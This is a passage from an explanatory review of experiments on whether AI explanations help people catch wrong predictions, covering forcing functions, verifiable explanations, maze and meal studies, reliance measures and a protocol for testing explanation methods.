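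One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

| What participants read | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
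| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Verdict and percentage only | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.164). Fewer people opened all the documents in the two groups with explanations (55% and 57%) than in the group without them (83%), so some people seem to have read the explanation instead of the evidence. Participants who trusted the model more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less.

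Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence helped people assess the model successfully, whatever kind of explanation they saw. This is plausible, and their participants relied on wrong verdicts far less often than Kim and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers. But the experiment had no comparison group without access to the evidence. Participants could also choose more research, which is easier than committing to the opposite answer. A fact-checker might welcome that caution, but participants could choose more research without deciding that the verdict was wrong.

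In an early trial, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. Several participants read the documents and paid little attention to the model. The researchers then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim so that people would consider the model's output. Readers may not need the model's reasons at all when the evidence is short and easy to reach. If the evidence ran to a hundred pages, they would need some guide to it, and a guide that quoted selectively could mislead them.

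Readers who can see the evidence still have to judge its quality. The researchers left out the documents' sources so that participants' opinions of particular publishers would not affect the results. Participants complained about this and looked for other signs of quality. Some trusted documents more because they contained statistics, even though a made-up document can contain statistics too.

### Would reasons from a stronger model help more?

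Developers have released stronger models than any in these experiments. Because a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, its explanations could look more helpful without making people any better at catching its remaining mistakes.

Better writing might help with those mistakes, for example if a model described its doubts more clearly. Cohen and colleagues' small LSAT experiment with ChatGPT-5 gives some reason for hope. But explanations from GPT-5.1, also a recent model, did not help people correct bad advice about cars. The tasks may explain the difference, since readers can check an argument about a logic puzzle against the puzzle but can't work out what a car is worth from a few sentences about its mileage.

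A stronger model might contradict itself less often, which would remove one of the few clues that helped readers reject wrong answers. Marusich and colleagues ran their prompts on newer models and compared the predictions and text with GPT-4o's. They didn't expect the newer models to change the results substantially, but they didn't show participants the new explanations. A direct test would give readers the same right and wrong answers and vary only which model wrote the reasons.

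## What does help people notice a wrong prediction?

In the apartment experiments, most of the harm from visible weights disappeared when people priced the apartments first or read a warning about odd layouts, even though the explanation stayed the same. Other researchers have tried similar changes on other tasks and looked for explanations that are easier to check or that address what a person is likely to get wrong. Some of these methods reduced over-reliance, but most have a drawback, and the evidence for several comes from a single experiment.

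### Thinking before the advice appears

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely study each explanation, and instead decide whether to follow a model's advice based on a general impression of its competence, which takes less effort. Doctors have a similar problem with hasty diagnoses, and some use checklists or deliberate pauses to make themselves think again. Medical researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions.

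For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized on the plate and recommended substitutions, with the carbohydrate saving and the similarity in flavour for each. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing an ingredient that contained few. A careful participant could notice this by comparing the AI's list with the photograph.

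In the ordinary designs, participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to revise it. The analysis covers 199 people from Mechanical Turk, each of whom used two designs. The table shows what they did when the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, and how people without AI did on the same meals.

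| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | n/a | 27% | 26% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003), and people who stopped following the AI mostly found the right ingredient instead of making a different mistake. Still, people did far better without the AI on meals where it was wrong, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The benefit was also smaller for the full decision, which included finding the best replacement. The share of people who followed wrong advice on the full decision fell from 30% to 26%, which was not significant, while the share of correct decisions rose from 3% to 9% (p = 0.003).

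Forcing did not make decisions more accurate overall, as people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was right for three-quarters of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing is worthwhile only where missing an AI mistake does more harm than rejecting good advice.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between acceptability and performance, mainly because people who did well when the AI's advice was wrong tended to give lower ratings for trust and preference. But noticing an AI's mistakes is a good reason to trust it less, so catching errors may partly explain the low ratings.

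The researchers also asked participants how much they enjoy demanding mental work, a trait called need for cognition. Among high scorers, forcing cut over-reliance on the ingredient choice from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think. However, the share of right ingredients rose by similar amounts in the two groups, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The gap appears mainly in the full decision, and the paper includes no direct test of whether the groups benefited differently. The high scorers were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones.

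The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, but the groups were too small to show that making people wait works as well as having them answer first. Answering first has more support from other work. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions if they saw a model's recommendation only after deciding alone, and the third apartment experiment also suggests that answering first helps. But people also answered first in Matschak and colleagues' car experiment, and the advice still made them less accurate.

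### Making the answer easy to check

A person who thinks hard about a prediction may still be unable to tell whether it is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI predicts that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the prediction or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall.

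Many problems are like this, hard to solve but easy to check. A computer may need to search an enormous number of combinations to find out whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. It can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once. But finding that a proposed solution is wrong may not show whether a correct one exists. If the AI's path goes through a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out.

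Most explanations in the experiments so far do not allow such a check. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that states this, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. If it labels a film review positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible. The same type of explanation, highlighted text, therefore allows a check in one case but not in the other.

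Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations of a model's reasoning seldom expose its errors. A model can reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason, as with the film review. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and a reader who rejects the reason may then reject the answer too. Even a reader who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem themselves. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore consider it more important that people can check an explanation than that it describes the model faithfully.

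To support the argument, they sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. They judged that it did not in 24 cases. In 21 of these, people working with the model did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three, the pair did better both with and without explanations. In the five cases where the explanation did allow verification, people working with the model always did better than either alone.

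The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. They counted the law school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment among the cases where explanations didn't let people verify the answer. Yet when Cohen and colleagues later used questions from the same test, a language model's explanations helped students correct wrong answers. Perhaps those explanations were easier to check, but testing the theory would require measuring how easy an explanation is to check before seeing whether it helped.

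Checking also reveals only that an answer is wrong, and the person still has to find a better one. If someone can always tell whether the AI is right, and otherwise solves the problem alone, then

accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h,

where p is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's own. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate reaches 55%. Even a poor model can therefore be useful if its mistakes are easy to spot. But for a forecast, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can check the answer when the decision is due.

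### Mazes with the path drawn in

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects over-reliance. The researchers argue that people weigh this effort against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it saves a lot of work, but not if the task is already easy or the explanation takes as long to check as the task takes to do.

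In five studies with 731 people, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. Half of the 340 participants in the first study saw only the suggestion. The others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

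The table shows how much the highlighted path reduced over-reliance. The estimates come from the researchers' statistical models and are not percentages. A positive number means people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the path.

| Mazes | Estimated reduction | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
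| Hard, new participants with bonuses | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

The path clearly reduced over-reliance in the hard mazes, and an exploratory analysis found that it also made people more accurate there. Vasconcelos and colleagues replicated this result in their fourth study (the last row), in which 114 new participants did the hard mazes. The evidence that the path doesn't help in easier mazes is weaker. The interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include a benefit as large as the one estimated for hard mazes, and the researchers had expected a benefit in medium mazes but did not find one.

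In the second study, another group received the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right, down"). The list contained the same information as the highlighted line, but participants had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people with the highlighted path in both medium and hard mazes, and about as many as people who saw no path. So an explanation can fail to help people notice a mistake even when it contains all the information they need to find it.

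The fourth study also varied the reward for each correct maze, which was one cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Participants over-relied on the AI less when the reward was higher. In the fifth study, 76 people repeatedly chose whether to do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits or to also see a path, either highlighted or written as directions, for fewer credits. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones. These results support the idea that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort. The participants worked online for a few dollars, so they may have valued their effort differently from a doctor or a judge.

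The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible error and every right answer with a correct path. In two earlier studies, the researchers had tried a more realistic task, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia and the explanation highlighted the answer. They stopped both studies early because the explanations did not appear to have a large effect. They suspect that people could easily skim five paragraphs without the highlights, so the explanation saved little work. This is consistent with their theory, but their studies did not confirm it on ordinary text.

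For longer texts, a link to the passage that supports an answer may be the nearest equivalent to a path through a maze. Similar source links helped chatbot users in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

### Addressing the mistake a person is likely to make

An explanation can also be hard to use because it repeats what people already know. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, point out that people who ask why an AI recommends something often want to know why it didn't recommend the alternative they had in mind (the "foil"). A typical explanation lists everything in favour of the AI's choice, including advantages the foil shares.

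Suppose a patient with sore knees needs more exercise. The AI recommends swimming, but most people would have suggested running. Both are good for the heart, so a contrastive explanation would mention only that swimming is easier on the knees.

To produce such explanations, the researchers used one model to choose the best exercise and a second to predict what an average person would choose. Their software then identified the differences between the two choices, and a language model put them into words. Predicting people's choice avoids asking users for their own answer first, which people tend to dislike.

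The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. One group worked without AI, and another saw conventional explanations. The other three saw contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's answer with an alternative, called the foil. The foil was the predicted human choice in one group, a random alternative in another, and the answer the participant had just given in the third. People who saw the predicted foil improved their own skill at the task significantly more than people who saw conventional explanations, and their decisions were no less accurate.

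People learned less from the random foil than from the predicted one, but the difference was only marginally significant, so it is uncertain whether anticipating the right misconception matters. Using the participant's own answer as the foil made no significant difference to learning or accuracy, but it made people feel less competent and less autonomous than the predicted foil did. A predicted foil may therefore offer some of the benefit of having people answer first without annoying them.

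Buçinca and colleagues emphasize what people learned rather than how they handled wrong advice. They argue that skilled people are better able to recognize and override an AI's mistakes, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They also measured only short-term learning, in one experiment on one task. To use their method, a developer would need data on how people usually answer, and a single model of the average person will be wrong about many individuals.

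When the AI is wrong and the user is right, a contrastive explanation could also mislead the user, because reasons against their specific answer might be more persuasive than a general list of reasons. To detect this, an experiment on contrastive explanations would need to report results for wrong advice separately.

### Learning how the last case turned out

People could also learn from experience when a model is reliable, but only if they find out the right answers. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) examined how often studies allow this by re-analysing 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The meta-analysis had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Participants typically did about 30 cases in a single session, with no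 practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answer after each case in at least one condition.

Berger and colleagues compared these conditions with the rest. They measured synergy, the standardized difference in performance between people working with an AI and whichever of the two was better alone. A negative number means the combination was worse. The table gives the estimates, with 95% credible intervals in parentheses.

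| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback was associated with a gain of 0.60 (0 to 0.94) when the AI gave explanations, but there was no evidence that it mattered without them. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations show people what to pay attention to, and that feedback then teaches them when to believe the AI.

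However, no study in the collection varied feedback experimentally. The ten studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or better-matched models. With only ten, one or two unusual results could account for much of the difference. A gain in synergy also doesn't show that people caught more mistakes.

Feedback may be necessary for people to learn from explanations, but it isn't sufficient. In two experiments described earlier, Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after each review and Marusich and colleagues gave it after each case, but explanations did not make people significantly more accurate in either experiment. An analyst comparing studies would still find explanations, feedback and positive synergy together in the review tasks, even though the explanations had no measurable benefit.

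Outside experiments, feedback is often slow or incomplete. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. People can practise on old cases with known outcomes before they use the model.

### Knowing which cases to hand over

Someone who cannot judge a particular prediction may still know whether the model is likely to do better than they would. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which professionals either made each prediction themselves or delegated it to an AI, and earned more for doing well. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments in large German cities. In the second, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans.

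Some participants, chosen at random, first saw SHAP charts of how each input influenced the AI's predictions in general, along with three examples. The rest knew nothing about how the AI worked. Participants received no feedback and did not see the AI's predictions until the end.

The charts made participants' confidence a better guide to how well they performed. Those who saw the charts delegated more often and made better choices about what to delegate. This happened mainly when the charts showed participants that the AI's logic differed from their own, which reduced their overconfidence. The paper illustrates this with a loan officer who discovers that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client. She had thought this was unimportant, so she begins to doubt her judgment of new clients and delegates those cases.

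Participants seem to have benefited from the charts by learning something about their own limits. The charts did not change how they approached the task or how well they understood the AI. The benefit appeared in two professions with different tasks, so it is better supported than most results here, although the same researchers ran both experiments.

Fok and Weld recommend a similar standard for judging reliance. They would call it appropriate if the person went with the model or their own judgment, whichever was more likely to be right, even if the answer turned out to be wrong. For example, if two loan applicants have identical applications and only one repays, nobody could have known to follow the model in one case and override it in the other.

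But delegation does not expose wrong predictions, because a loan officer who hands over a case has no chance to catch an error in it. *Knowing (Not) to Know* also acknowledges that explanations could encourage over-reliance if they lower people's confidence where their own judgment was sound. For example, an estate agent who read the apartment model's weights might conclude that she had been undervaluing bathrooms and hand over the apartments that the model overpriced.

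### Marking the suspect steps

The warning in the apartment task helped by showing people where to look. In the third maze study, a more obvious signal seemed to eliminate over-reliance. For 15 participants, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. But the researchers knew in advance where the AI had gone wrong, and a real maze program that could detect an illegal path would not recommend it.

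Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built ReasonDiag, a tool that tries to find such problems in the reasoning traces of language models. They first surveyed nine experienced users, who complained that traces were long and repetitive and that they struggled to see which earlier statements supported a conclusion. Some checked facts in a web browser, and one wanted a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors.

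ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to pick out those that make a checkable claim. It then works out which earlier statements each claim depends on. For factual claims, it searches the web for evidence. For logical steps, it translates the statements into formulas, and a separate program tests whether the conclusion follows.

In one example, a model calculates how many years passed between the Hubble telescope's launch and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. The subtraction follows from the premise, but the telescope was launched in 1990, so only the factual check would catch the mistake. A diagram of the steps shows users where an error occurs, which later steps depend on it, and what evidence the tool found.

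Chen and colleagues evaluated ReasonDiag with a technical test of its error detection, two case studies and interviews with 16 people. They report that it helped users understand traces, find wrong steps and identify their causes. Interviews are a good way to learn whether people can use such a display and what confuses them, but they cannot establish how many more wrong answers people would reject with the tool, or how people respond when it marks a correct step as wrong. Such false alarms are likely because the tool is designed to treat a claim as an error if it finds no evidence or conflicting evidence.

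The diagram may also mislead someone who wants to know why the model went wrong. ReasonDiag infers from the text which statements support a conclusion. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, readers who made this kind of inference were poor at identifying what had influenced the model. A marked step can therefore be a real mistake without having caused the wrong answer.

Errors the tool misses could be a bigger problem for users than false alarms. A user can check a marked step against the evidence on the screen and decide that it is fine. But if the tool marks three steps in a trace of a hundred, the user has little reason to read the 97 unmarked steps and may assume the tool has confirmed them.

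## How far can these experiments be trusted?

In many of the experiments above, people predicted a model's output or rated its explanations. Researchers use these proxy tasks because they are easier to study than real decisions. The results are useful for choosing a method only if they also hold for real decisions.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this by using the same two types of explanation in a proxy task and a real one. In both tasks, the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed meals. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75% of the meals. It explained its answer either by listing the main ingredients it recognized or by showing four photographs of meals it considered similar.

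In the proxy task, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, a separate sample of 102 people made the decision themselves. Sixty-five of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, and the rest saw recommendations alone or had no AI help. Everyone who saw explanations got ingredient lists for half the meals and example photographs for the other half.

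| Measure | Ingredient list | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Proxy task: preferred by | 38% | 62% |
| Proxy task: AI's decision predicted | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Real task: preferred by | 63% | 37% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

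People preferred the photographs in the proxy task and the ingredient lists in the real one, although the photographs helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes (p = 0.01). A developer who went by prediction accuracy would have had no reason to choose either. One who went by ratings from the real task would have chosen the lists, which were worse for catching mistakes, while ratings from the proxy task would have led to the photographs, but apparently by luck.

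Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the difference. People in the proxy task had to study the explanations and found the ingredient lists more tiring, while people making their own decisions could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. When 11 other people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations too.

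The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation. The researchers report that explanations raised overall accuracy in the real task from 68% to 74% (p = 0.02). But their test seems to have treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as if each came from a different person, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

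The experiments with alien diets and heatmaps of huskies therefore show how well people can use an explanation when the task requires it. They are weaker evidence of how well people use explanations while busy making their own decisions.

### No significant difference, or no difference?

Many comparisons in the earlier sections found no significant difference. This can mean that the true effect is close to zero, or that the study was too imprecise to detect a larger effect. A confidence interval helps tell these apart.

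On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-input model deviated from its predictions by $155,000 on average, compared with $151,000 for people with the eight-input black box (t = 0.67). The t-statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one sample to another. This makes it possible to work out the interval:

difference = $155,000 − $151,000 = $4,000

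standard error ≈ $4,000 / 0.67 ≈ $6,000

95% interval ≈ $4,000 ± 1.96 × $6,000 ≈ −$8,000 to +$16,000

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted a negative difference, meaning people would stay closer to the clear model. The interval excludes any such benefit larger than about $8,000, or 5% of the average deviation. The clear model therefore made no large difference here, although it might have made a small one. The published averages are rounded, so the ends of the interval could be off by a few thousand dollars, but that would not change this conclusion.

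By contrast, the null results from Hase and Bansal's much smaller tests leave room for a benefit that any hospital would want.

The null results for beer and book reviews are more informative. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) re-analysed Bansal and colleagues' data and calculated intervals for how much explaining the AI's answer changed accuracy. The intervals were −2 to 0 percentage points for beer reviews and 0 to +2 points for book reviews. A company could reasonably decide that a gain of at most two points is not worth the effort. Ideally, researchers would choose the smallest worthwhile effect before the study, then check whether the whole interval falls below it.

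### Who took part and what they saw

A precise estimate can still be wrong if the study differs from real use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people's reliance on AI, 20 of which used laypeople or crowd workers. Someone who earns a few dollars whatever the outcome has little reason to study an explanation. Such experiments therefore probably understate how much explanations help a motivated reader and overstate how often people follow bad advice. The maze experiments, where larger bonuses reduced over-reliance, support this. Participants who click at random also pull measured benefits and harms towards zero.

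Sessions are also short. The meal experiments took seven to ten minutes on average, which gave people little time to learn how to use an explanation. This would make explanations look less useful than they could become with practice. But people might also stop reading explanations after a month of using them at work, in which case short sessions would make them look more useful than they are.

Few experiments include many cases where the AI is wrong. This mainly makes it hard to estimate precisely how well people correct the AI's errors, and easy to miss harm. Recruiting more people helps only up to a point, because if a thousand people judge the same three mistakes, the result may still depend on which three were chosen.

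The AI's error rate matters too. In some experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time, which may make people more wary, so these experiments may overstate how well people would catch a good model's rare mistakes. An AI that is much more accurate than people makes explanations look more helpful than they are, because people can improve their accuracy just by agreeing with it more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, which had this problem.

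Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a simulated AI. Researchers who invent an AI's mistakes can choose ones that a careful participant could spot, such as the paths that went through maze walls. This probably makes explanations look more useful than they would be with a real model, whose mistakes may not show up in the explanation.

Adding an explanation also changes what people see on the screen, which can affect them whatever the explanation contains. Lai and Tan included a group that saw randomly highlighted words. According to Guo and colleagues' re-analysis, LIME's highlights raised accuracy by 10 points (7 to 13) compared with the AI's prediction alone, but random highlights raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Without the random group, a researcher would have credited LIME with the whole gain. Experiments without such a control probably overstate the value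 of an explanation's content. In the meal experiments, the two explanations differed in format as well as content, so people may have caught more mistakes with photographs because it is easier to compare a photograph with another photograph than with words.

Selective reporting would probably exaggerate benefits, since researchers and journals tend to prefer positive results. Haag found that weaker studies reported larger gains, which is consistent with selective reporting, but weak methods could also inflate the gains on their own. Surprising evidence of harm can attract attention too, so the bias may not always favour explanations.

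Flexible analysis has similar effects. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes its analysis as exploratory and reports some intervals at 99% confidence, others at 95%, and one at 90%. The 90% interval, for skilled participants who saw no explanation, runs from 0.2 to 10.0 points. At the usual 95%, it would include zero. Registering the analysis in advance, as the researchers in the apartment study did, leaves less room for such choices.

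Finally, nobody has tested most methods on people. Suh and colleagues found human studies in 0.7% of papers. For the true share to be 5%, their search would have had to miss about 785 studies, or six out of every seven. The evidence in the earlier sections therefore comes largely from a few popular methods, such as LIME, SHAP and heatmaps, and we can conclude little from it about the rest.

### Which number counts as reliance?

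Researchers also measure reliance in different ways. Ten of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used the traditional measures, which count how often people end up accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting right advice (under-reliance). Another ten compared people's answers before and after the advice, using two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers corrected after right advice) / (all wrong first answers followed by right advice)

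relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first answers followed by wrong advice)

The remaining two experiments used odds ratios based on the same kinds of cases.

The measures can give conflicting results. Suppose an AI gives the wrong answer to ten yes-or-no questions. A person had already given the same wrong answer to six and the right answer to four. After seeing the advice, she changes one of her right answers. She now agrees with the AI on seven of the ten, so her over-reliance is 70%. But she kept three of her four right answers, so her relative self-reliance is 75%. Over-reliance, the traditional measure, includes the six mistakes she had made without the AI. Relative self-reliance leaves them out, although a good explanation might have led her to reconsider them.

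Casolin and colleagues found a similar conflict in real data. They asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs, with help from an AI that was right about seven of them. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw two similar photographs with the influential areas highlighted.

| Measure | No explanation | Highlighted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 41.1% | 50.4% |
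| Relative self-reliance | 88.8% | 72.7% |
| Accuracy before advice | 59.7% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy after advice | 66.9% | 63.4% |

People with explanations accepted more useful corrections from the AI (higher relative AI reliance) but also abandoned more of their own right answers (lower relative self-reliance). A researcher who reported only one of these measures could call the explanations helpful or harmful, depending on which one they chose. If the groups were about the same size, the loss in self-reliance was more than three standard errors and the gain in AI reliance only about one and a half, so the evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit.

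The result can also depend on how researchers average it. In an example from Casolin and colleagues, one person always ignores correct advice and another always follows it. If each starts with one wrong answer, the pair corrects one of two, so their pooled relative AI reliance is 50%. If the person who follows advice starts with two wrong answers, the pair corrects two of three, and the pooled figure rises to 67%, even though neither person treats advice differently. Casolin and colleagues therefore calculate a score for each person and average those scores, which gives 50% in both cases.

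The same name can refer to different measures. The text of Raees and Papangelis's review defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice, but the formula in its appendix counts only cases in which people changed a right answer to a wrong one. Readers who compare over-reliance rates from two papers need to check the formulas first.

The newer measures also affect what people do, because they require people to answer before seeing the model's advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. In the third apartment experiment, a similar procedure seemed to protect people from the model's mistakes. Experiments where people answer first may therefore understate over-reliance among users who see the advice immediately.

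### How much could an ideal user gain?

When an explanation makes no difference, it may contain nothing useful, or people may fail to use it. Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by calculating what an ideal user could achieve. This user knows how often each outcome occurs with each pattern of information and always chooses the action with the best expected result.

In their example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and doing nothing scores 0.5. R₀ is the best average score for someone who must treat every patient the same way, and Rₓ is the score of an ideal user who sees each patient's data. The difference, Rₓ − R₀, is the most that anyone could gain by using the data to treat patients differently. Using hospital records, the researchers estimated it at about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of R₀.

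An ideal user who already has the data and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation:

R(data, prediction, explanation) = R(data, prediction)

Methods such as LIME compute the explanation from the data and the prediction, so it cannot add information about the patient. It can help only people who overlook or misjudge something in the information they already have. To estimate how much they overlook, researchers can collect people's decisions without explanations and calculate how well an ideal user would do knowing only those decisions. The gap between that score and Rₓ is the room for improvement.

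If the gap is small, no explanation could have helped much, and a null result mostly reflects the choice of task. If the gap is large but the explanation adds little to what people's decisions already reveal, the problem is probably the explanation. If the explanation does add information and people still don't improve, they may need a clearer display, more training or a better reason to make the effort.

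For the beer reviews, Guo and colleagues found that the explanations added almost no information to people's own decisions. They say their method would have predicted the null result, but they already knew that result when they did the calculation. For the hotel reviews, people were poor at spotting fakes unaided, and LIME's highlights contained information they lacked. But random highlights also improved accuracy, even though they contain no information about whether a review is fake. People may have followed an accurate AI more often, so a gain in accuracy does not prove that they used the information in the explanation.

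The 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues applies the same idea to over-reliance. It covers only cases where the person and the AI disagree, and separates following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose they disagree on ten yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right about six. Someone who follows the AI on six questions relies on it the right amount overall. But if the AI is wrong on two of those six, the person also rejects two of its right answers, and gets only six of the ten right.

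When the researchers applied this to Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment, they found that people followed the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling these people to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good, because they needed help seeing which answers to doubt.

Such benchmarks are hard to estimate. If every case is a unique text, a calculation that treats each one separately can match every text to its correct answer, which makes the ideal user look perfect. The 2024 analysis mainly used an optimistic estimate of this kind, but a stricter version that grouped similar cases led to the same conclusions. The evidence that a gap exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

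### Testing a method before adopting it

A hospital, bank or software team can test an explanation method on its own staff, using old cases with known outcomes:

1. Decide who will use the method and for which decision. Write down what each kind of mistake costs, the smallest improvement that would justify adopting the method, and how you will analyse the results.
2. Have some users decide alone and others with the model's predictions and confidence. If predictions already bring them close to the best achievable result, stop there, because an explanation has little left to improve.
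3. Randomly assign users to see predictions alone, predictions with the explanation, or predictions with an uninformative display of the same format, such as random highlights. Keep the cases and the rest of the screen the same.
4. Use the model's real mistakes, at close to their real rate, and vary them between users. Detecting a rise in corrected mistakes from 30% to 40%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 350 judgments of wrong advice per group. If each user sees five mistakes, that means at least 70 users per group, and more in practice because one person's answers tend to be alike.
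5. Let users work as they normally would, including under time pressure. Don't ask for an answer before the advice or for thoughts aloud unless the real procedure will include them.
6. Report how often users follow right advice, how often they correct wrong advice, and how long they take, each with a confidence interval. Collect ratings as well, but don't choose a method by them.
7. If the explanation passes, introduce it for some users first and repeat the measurements after a few months, when the novelty has worn off.
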